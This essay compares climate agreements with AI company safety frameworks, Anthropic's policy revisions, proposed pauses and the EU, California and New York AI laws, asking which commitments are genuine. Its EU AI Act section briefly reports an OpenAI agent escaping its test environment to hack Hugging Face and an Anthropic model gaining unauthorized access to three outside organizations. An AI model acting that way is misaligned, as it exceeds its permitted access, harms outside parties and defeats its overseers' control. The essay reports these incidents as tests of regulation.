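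According to Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf tries to refute Gardiner by arguing that renewables now cost less than fossil fuels, so cutting emissions no longer means that people today pay while only later generations benefit. Fritsch replies that emissions and investment in new fossil fuel projects have both risen since the Paris Agreement, and that investors care more about profit than about the price of energy.

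Even if Moellendorf is right about the costs, cheap renewables also change the benchmark, because a selfish generation might now choose emissions of 60 for its own benefit. Reaching 60 would then be very good for the climate but weak evidence that leaders were looking after later generations. A clean test requires action that still costs the present generation more than it gains.

Weak agreements are ambiguous too. The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler compare climate policy to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes the whole group to catch a stag, which everyone prefers. On this view, countries want strong climate action but are stuck because none can rely on the rest. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replies that if governments favor the current generation, a weak agreement may already be the outcome they prefer.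 Both accounts predict weak agreements, so another one does little to decide between them. A government's response when enough others offer deep cuts would be more revealing. A government that was only stuck should accept, while one that already had what it wanted would probably find a new reason to refuse.

Gardiner sees the failures of the past 25 years as strong evidence for his analysis. They are some evidence, since deep and costly cuts over those years would have counted against it. But other theories also predicted failure. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, for example, consider it normal for global diplomacy to fail at a problem this hard, which would explain the failures without anyone passing off a sham as a solution.

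The best evidence against the charge that a single instrument is a shadow solution would be that a government accepts costs its own voters won't recover and keeps paying them after a change of leadership. Emissions well below a forecast made before the negotiations would also count, unless cheaper technology explains the difference. The charge is testable only if the critic can say how large that difference would have to be, and by what date.

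### What the indicators leave out

Gardiner uses a different checklist. In his 2004 article on Kyoto, he set out four criteria that a defensible successor would need to meet, and he applies the same criteria to Paris.

| Criterion | Requirement | Closest indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | A global cap tighter than Kyoto's that falls over time | Backloading, reviews |
| Universality | All countries included, with limits on almost all of them | None |
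| Compliance | Stricter rules without opt-outs, tied to issues such as trade and security | Verification and enforcement, reviews |
| Fairness | Equitable shares of the burden, and responsibility for damage that nobody prevented | None |

The two lists have different purposes. The indicators mostly help to predict whether a promise will change what its author does. They don't directly measure whether the change would be large enough or who would bear the burden. The sea-wall agreement for people over fifty could pass on all five, with spending that starts at once, exact targets, inspectors, fines and regular reviews that tighten the rules, and still leave people in the next century unprotected from deadly floods.

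Gardiner's criteria can mislead in the opposite direction. He himself describes an optimistic reading in which the Paris Agreement does well on most of them. It has a stricter temperature goal than earlier agreements, it covered more than 90 percent of global emissions in 2015, and it deals with loss and damage in poor countries. He rejects this reading largely because the pledges are voluntary, vague and unenforced, which are the kinds of weakness the indicators detect.

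Judging whether an instrument is adequate also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be settled by reading a treaty's text. In 2024 Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C of warming this century as its central estimate, with a 10 percent chance of 3.6°C or more. A government content with even odds of success can therefore do much less than one that wants to be 90 percent sure. Gardiner thinks that a 50 percent chance is a shamefully low level of protection to offer future generations, and that hardly anyone in public debate has tried to defend it.

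Fairness is harder to fit in, because an unfair treaty may still deal with the danger. Gardiner notes that Bangladesh emits so little per person that it would already comply with a global cut of 50–80 percent. A treaty that made every country cut by the same percentage could pass all five indicators and reduce emissions enough, and so be a genuine commitment, while treating Bangladesh unjustly. Fairness among people alive today also does not guarantee fairness to future generations. Gardiner worries that rich groups could win over poorer ones with a share of the profits from more fossil fuel, at the expense of people not yet born.

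### Two ways to measure credibility

Researchers have tried to rate climate pledges more systematically. Averchenkova and Bassi define credibility as the likelihood that policymakers will keep their promises. They looked less at the pledges than at the countries making them, and scored the members of the G20, a group of large economies, on eight factors:

- climate laws and policies
- a decision-making process that makes policy hard to reverse
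- public bodies responsible for climate change
- the balance between carbon and environmental lobbies
- a history of joining environmental agreements
- public awareness of climate change
- performance on past climate commitments
- any past repeal of major climate laws

The European Union, its largest members and South Korea did well on most factors. Canada, China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those with room for improvement on most. Averchenkova and Bassi did not combine the scores into a single number, because no studies showed how much each factor mattered (its likelihood ratio).

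They also left out political leadership and consensus, because these can change quickly and are hard to measure. That omission mattered for the United States, which they rated at least moderately well on all but one factor. In 2017 a new president announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement.

In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed 829 negotiators and scientists with close knowledge of the governments. The respondents came from more than 150 countries and were surveyed between September 2020 and January 2021. Each rated how confident they were that their home country would honor its Paris pledge, and how ambitious the pledge was given the country's economic strength. They also rated the EU and eight other major emitters. The EU ranked first for credibility and the United States and Brazil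 ranked last, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*.

The quality of a country's government institutions explained more of the differences in credibility than any other factor, while expected climate damage and dependence on fossil fuels explained very little. Poorer countries' pledges also looked more credible, other things being equal. A comment reprinted in Tsinghua University's *Editor's notes* suggests that the experts may have been expecting climate finance to arrive, in which case those pledges would be only as credible as rich countries' promises to provide it.

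Averchenkova and Bassi warned that the least ambitious pledges may look the most credible because they are the easiest to keep. In their survey of experts, Victor and colleagues found that more ambitious pledges were more credible when ambition was rated by the experts themselves, and they take this as evidence that the core logic of the Paris Agreement is working. But when they used an independent measure of what each country would have to do to keep warming to 1.5°C, more ambitious pledges were less credible, which is consistent with the warning.

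The second result deserves more weight when looking for shadow solutions, because it compares pledges with the size of the danger. The first result may partly reflect general opinions of a government, since the same people rated both its ambition and its reliability. Negotiators were more confident than scientists about their own countries, but that difference shrank or disappeared when both groups judged other countries. The negotiators may have known more about their own governments or been loyal to them.

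Neither method measures additionality, and both record expectations instead of results. Their advantage over the table of famous cases is that the researchers published their ratings before anyone knew the outcome. Many of the rated pledges run to 2030, so once that year's emissions figures are in, someone can check which of the eight factors predicted the outcome and which experts were right.

### What happens when drafters know the indicators?

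Drafters can use any published list of warning signs to make a weak commitment look serious. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. A government can add a milestone for next year that it is already certain to meet, appoint an outside auditor but let the auditor see only the paperwork, or promise an annual review that ministers need only "consider".

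Suppose 60 percent of genuine commitments and 20 percent of shadow solutions name an outside verifier. Genuine commitments are then three times as likely to name one. If drafters learn that critics look for a named verifier, and the share of shadow solutions with one rises to half, genuine commitments are only 1.2 times as likely to name one, and its presence is close to worthless as evidence.

Some of Averchenkova and Bassi's factors are easier to fake than others. Governments directly control three of them: laws, decision-making processes and public bodies. Averchenkova and Bassi sensibly advise governments that want to become more credible to start with these. But a government can also set up a climate council for show and get credit for it under a scoring system that only checks whether the council exists. A record of keeping past promises takes years to build and is much harder to fake.

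The features hardest to game are those that would burden an insincere government more than a sincere one, such as money already spent on steps that are hard to reverse, or a default rule the government can't block. For other features, an assessor has to check more than the wording of the clause. With a verifier, that means finding out who appoints it, what it may inspect, how many staff it has and whether it has ever published a finding that embarrassed its funders.

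Gaming the indicators can still do some good, because a council created for show may hire people who take the work seriously. That is a reason to hope the council will improve later, but it doesn't make the council a sign of good faith.

### An order of questions

An assessor can guard against some of these errors by asking questions in a particular order. The first two questions below come before any close reading of the clauses because clever drafting has the least effect on their answers.

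1. How much would have to happen to deal with the risk, and for whose benefit? An assessor who answers this after reading the text may simply adopt the signatories' own idea of what is enough.
2. What would each party do anyway, judging by forecasts from before the negotiations?
3. What must the present leaders do before they leave office, and could a named body find that they had failed?
4. What would failure cost them, and can they avoid the cost by leaving?
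5. If the promise proves too weak, what changes without everyone's consent?
6. Would a sincere party in the same position have produced the same weaknesses? Features with a single cause should count roughly once.
7. What evidence would change the verdict, and by when?

Under the Baku finance goal, for example, developed countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year, far short of the roughly $1.3 trillion that developing countries and an independent expert group had called for. Donors have a record of relabeling aid, so it is also doubtful how much of the money will be new. The goal has no yearly schedule or penalties, and it stays at $300 billion unless governments agree to raise it.

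Several of these warning signs probably share one cause, donor governments' reluctance to commit their future parliaments. Sincere governments might have hesitated over that too, so the shortfall and the relabeling are stronger evidence than the missing schedule and penalties. Together, the shortfall and the relabeling make a shadow solution likely but not certain. If donors started from $100 billion in 2024 and raised the total in equal steps, they would be paying about $170 billion by 2028. New money on that scale would be a good reason to reconsider this judgment, while a total still close to $100 billion would strengthen it.

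## What do the indicators say about AI companies' safety commitments?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to models the companies were already selling.

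In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the text. The security commitment, for example, concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The researchers asked whether each company had security practices for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access.

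Two researchers, working separately, answered every question for each of the 16 companies. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements with their coauthors. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report what models can and can't do | 64% |
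| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for weight security because it scores the software company Palantir at 0 percent in one place and 100 percent in another. The average company scored 53 percent across all the questions. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (both 67). Apple came last with 13 percent.

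Some of the high scores are weak evidence of commitment. Most companies got full marks for labeling, but half of the 16 make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

Vague wording also made it easy for companies to earn points. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got credit for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detecting child abuse material. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a main reason the scorers initially disagreed, and they question whether commitments this general mean anything.

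The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the study measures disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company that guards its model weights well may have good reason not to describe how, and would then score zero. Another company could score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. But at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

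The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, some of the highest-scoring companies promised little beyond what they already planned to do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor progress. The researchers recommend that companies report six months after making such promises, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

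### Deciding in advance when to stop

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories also promised to publish their safety policies before the next summit, held in Paris that month.

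These policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A company might decide that once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must use filters to block such requests and strongly protect the model's weights from theft. Companies use different terms. Anthropic has "capability thresholds", Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and OpenAI rates risky capabilities as "high" or "critical" (*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, 2025). METR, a group that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found thresholds in nine of them.

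Safety frameworks could help with the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Before training a model, a company can decide what would make it too dangerous to release. Once the model exists and customers are waiting, the company has a strong reason to judge it safe enough to release. The early decision helps only if the company can't easily reverse it.

Six signatories of the Seoul promise had not published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the field in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Two of them, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had none in June 2026. The promise to publish a framework was precise enough for anyone to see who had broken it, but it carried no penalty.

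### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, what safeguards it promises and who makes the decisions. They scored firm language ("we will") higher than discretionary language ("we may consider").

The other main grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using 37 indicators and evidence up to early June 2026.

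| Company | SaferAI score for framework (2025) | Index grade for framework (2026) | Index grade overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The median SaferAI score was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because SaferAI derived its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that copied the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems.

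All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to show that they had broken a commitment.

xAI shows how a company can escape a precise threshold. Its draft framework contained specific numbers, but Stelling and colleagues note that the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities.

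SaferAI graded only what the companies promise in their frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The index draws on more evidence, but its experts chose their own weights and mostly had to trust what the companies disclosed. The experts' main complaint about the leading companies was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

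### Who can change a threshold?

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and lists only the main changes.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full evaluations due every six months instead of three; an early sign that a model could copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
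| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Nothing | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No promise to meet the strictest standards regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | A company trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

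Anthropic has mostly become stricter about what it tells people and looser about what would force it to stop, even though the Seoul promise was about stopping. Stricter disclosure is still valuable, because outsiders can't judge a risk they don't know about.

The chief executive and the official responsible for Anthropic's safety policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, but does not need the trust's agreement. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can legally loosen a rule just before the rule would bind.

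The change of May 14, 2025 came close to this. Anthropic narrowed its security standard that day, and eight days later applied it to a model for the first time. Anthropic said it narrowed the standard because the standard mainly guarded against large numbers of outside users misusing a model, and a few skilled insiders added little to that risk. That may be correct, but it would be easier to believe if an outside body had had the power to refuse the change.

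In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than its three-month rule allowed (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The lapse could be identified only because the rule set an exact deadline, but Anthropic was free to change that deadline after missing it.

Anthropic's changes are at least easy to follow because it publishes a log of them with reasons. It also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. This review covers procedures, as audits do in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, and doesn't assess whether the models are safe. Anthropic must get a fuller outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research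 and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

The new public safety goals are even less binding, and Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments". In its log of changes to the goals, Anthropic (2026) doubts that isolated computer networks will be feasible within one or two years, though it still plans to finish the first phase of that project. The company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

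At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove that power. The Institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. At both companies, the people who would lose most from a strict threshold have much influence over whether it applies.

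### What happens if a rival goes ahead?

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The firmest promises in the current version depend on Anthropic's competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

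| Situation when Anthropic has such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

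The last row describes a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

A condition that depends on every close competitor can easily go unmet. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of maintaining strong safeguards, the chance that all four do so is only 41 percent.

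OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. The Future of Life Institute warns that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

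The companies have a serious argument for these clauses. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Countries face the same dilemma over emissions, and promises to act if others do are a common way out of it, one that trade agreements depend on. However, Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its unconditional promise before a rival's conduct had forced it to.

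A conditional promise also works only when each side can see what the others are doing and has a reason to make them comply. Members of the Montreal Protocol reported their production and restricted trade with non-members. AI companies have no comparable way to check one another's safeguards, and a company loses little by falling behind on safety. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers.

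The companies also argue that fixed rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. It has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 because the concept was hard to define. These are good reasons to have rules that can change, but much weaker reasons to let a company decide when to change the rules it must obey, since Europe's competition rules stayed flexible for decades with judges interpreting them.

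People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replies that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

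If Karnofsky is right, the original pledge was weaker than it looked, and a careful reader could have found the escape clause in 2023. The open retreat is ambiguous evidence about sincerity, like Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto. An insincere company could have kept the stronger wording and quietly ignored it.

### Two announcements on November 30, 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters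 against misuse improve.

A delay passes the cost test if an insincere company would lose too much by imitating it. Suppose a six-week delay costs any company 5 units in lost sales and market position. A company that uses the time to improve its security might recover 3 through fewer thefts and failures, for a net cost of 2, while an insincere one recovers nothing. If being believed is worth 4, only the sincere company will delay. But if a company's chips or data would not have been ready until January anyway, announcing a delay costs it almost nothing. A training schedule that an outsider had seen before the announcement would help determine which case this is.

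Smaller experiments continue during the delay, which makes it less of a sacrifice. The pause in releases may be a stronger sign of genuine commitment, because it withholds finished products that customers would pay for.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. One likely reason is that research continues at Anthropic and elsewhere. The estimate shows that the delay gives the world little extra time, but not how much Anthropic gave up for it. It also leaves out any benefit from better security. The delay is a very small response to the danger, but it may still be a sincere one.

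The pause was also a one-time decision. After Anthropic had earlier changed its pace temporarily, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. A rule requiring a delay whenever a model crossed a threshold, with an outsider checking, would be more convincing than another voluntary pause of the same length.

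The same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web (2026), they proposed measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

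perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit could bar companies from going below a certain value until they have shown they are ready.

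Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. A company could, for example, stop at the agreed perplexity and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at writing software or attacking computers. Kaplan works for a competitor, but researchers can check this objection themselves by testing how much capability changes at a fixed perplexity.

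Making the proposal requires very little of OpenAI, because no limit applies until others agree. A company could have made it whether or not it was sincere. In July the Future of Life Institute had criticized earlier calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for a pause, because the pause would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped together and because the calls didn't define what would trigger it. The new proposal improves on those calls by naming a measure, even if it is a poor one. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so OpenAI could now show that it is serious by accepting a better measure, or by observing a limit itself for a fixed period while the companies negotiate.

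### The scores

Competition explains many of the warning signs in the table below, including the escape clauses and the reluctance to accept outside control, so these signs are not fully independent evidence of bad faith. The frameworks have led companies to publish and test more than the White House commitments required, and the provisions on publishing and testing look like modest but real commitments. The promise to stop when a model is too dangerous looks much more like a shadow solution, because the companies can revise it themselves and the leading ones have tied it to their rivals' conduct.

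| Instrument | Backloaded? | Vague? | Verification or enforcement missing? | Cheap to promise? | Can a review force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Slightly: existing models were exempt | Yes: "protecting children" | Both | Yes: some companies already did much of it | No review |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Partly: stopping matters only for future models | Partly: publishing is clear, "sufficiently" mitigated is not | Mostly: anyone can see who published, but there is no penalty | Yes: six signatories published nothing and paid no penalty | No: companies revise their own frameworks |
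| Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) | Partly: some safeguards apply now, promised delays come later | Partly: detailed thresholds, but a "strong argument" is enough | Partly: yearly outside check of procedures, no penalty in the policy | Partly: reports and safeguards cost money, but rivals' conduct can cancel a delay | No: the board can tighten or loosen it |
| OpenAI's framework | Partly: the strictest safeguards come later | Partly: few measurable thresholds | Mostly: outside testing, but leaders can overrule safety advice | Partly: it can adjust requirements if rivals are careless | No: the company decides |
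| Google DeepMind's framework | Partly: the strictest safeguards come later | Yes: much discretionary wording | Mostly: some outside testing, but no formal audit | Partly: adoption may depend on rivals | No: the company decides |
| Anthropic's training delay | No: it began at once | No: at least six weeks | Mostly: outsiders can't easily see the original schedule | Probably not, unless the company had to wait anyway | No review: a single decision |
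| OpenAI's proposed limits | Yes: nothing applies until others agree | Partly: it names a measure, but the limits are still open | Both, until there is an agreement | Yes: a proposal alone binds nobody | Possibly: companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit |

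## What do the indicators say about AI laws and international declarations?

AI laws have an advantage over company promises on several of the indicators. A company can't rewrite a law just before a rule would bind it, as it can with its own safety framework. Legislators can also let an outside authority inspect companies and punish them. But governments can still postpone a law, leave it unenforced or let companies decide what it requires.

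### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Another part covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The two parts have separate timetables, so a delay to the second is weak evidence of how seriously the EU takes the first.

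The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

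A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover may still be too small. Suppose that postponing a model by six weeks would cost a company a quarter of its sales during that time, or about 2.9 percent of annual turnover. If the company expects a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine for releasing the model too early is only 1 percent of turnover. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat. Leaving the EU would not help the company much, because it would lose its European customers, whereas Canada could leave Kyoto at almost no cost.

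Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. A signature is weak evidence of sincerity because the Act also binds companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the new powers. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

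On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. That is fairly quick progress for powers that are four months old, but neither company has yet been penalized for what happened.

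They may never have to, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, since a company's most capable models may be the ones it is still testing. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for feedstocks left a similar gap.

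The Commission also needs enough people to use its powers. Before those powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the staff.

### Is the postponement backloading or preparation?

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved them to December 2, 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

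In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained why they delayed the rules. The technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Legislators thought applying the rules on time would have raised costs more than was justified.

The delays were real. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that 14 of the 27 member states missed the deadline for naming any national authority. But governments then used their own lateness in setting up those authorities as a reason to give companies more time.

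Critics objected to the delay from the start. Digital rights groups such as EDRi called the wider package of changes a rollback of fundamental rights, and the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

Critics can also point to the amendment's treatment of existing products. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. If companies launched 100 such systems a month, a 16-month delay would exempt another 1,600, some of them for years. Software changes often, so many would lose the exemption sooner, but companies would also have a reason to avoid improving their systems.

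The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final text replaced this link with fixed dates. Fixed dates rule out an earlier start, but they are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive for companies that help write the standards to work slowly to gain time.

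The fixed dates are useful only if companies believe them. As with the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, companies that expect another postponement may not prepare, and their lack of preparation would then be a reason to postpone again. Legislators have already moved the date once, which makes it more reasonable to expect another postponement.

On balance, the delay looks more like late preparation than backloading, though a second postponement would be much harder to defend. Both new dates fall before the next European Parliament elections in 2029, so most of the people who voted for the delay will still be in office when the duties begin. The Commission also has to publish guidance for companies by August and September 2027.

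The same amendment banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban starts in December 2026, less than five months after the law's publication. But the amendment also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, by making it vaguer. Companies now have to "take measures to support" that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level, so it is hard to see how a company could fail to comply.

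### California and New York

The EU can remove a model from the market, while the two main American state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Those laws are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same |
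| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 gives legal force to a previously voluntary promise, because California's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its own safety framework. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. For example, the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unconditional promise to pause. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", which leaves the state less to enforce.

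An early dispute over SB 53 showed that a company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them unclearly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

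The fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The EU's law allows fines of up to 3 percent. A lawsuit could still damage a company's reputation or help people who sue it later.

The New York legislature first passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor, Kathy Hochul, cut the fines and removed the ban. Rost calls SB 53's incident reports the first mandatory ones for frontier models, but notes that the law gives the state no authority over releases.

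California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is accurately named, since it provides some transparency. This makes it a modest measure rather than a shadow solution. It would start to look like a shadow solution if politicians claimed that it made advanced AI safe.

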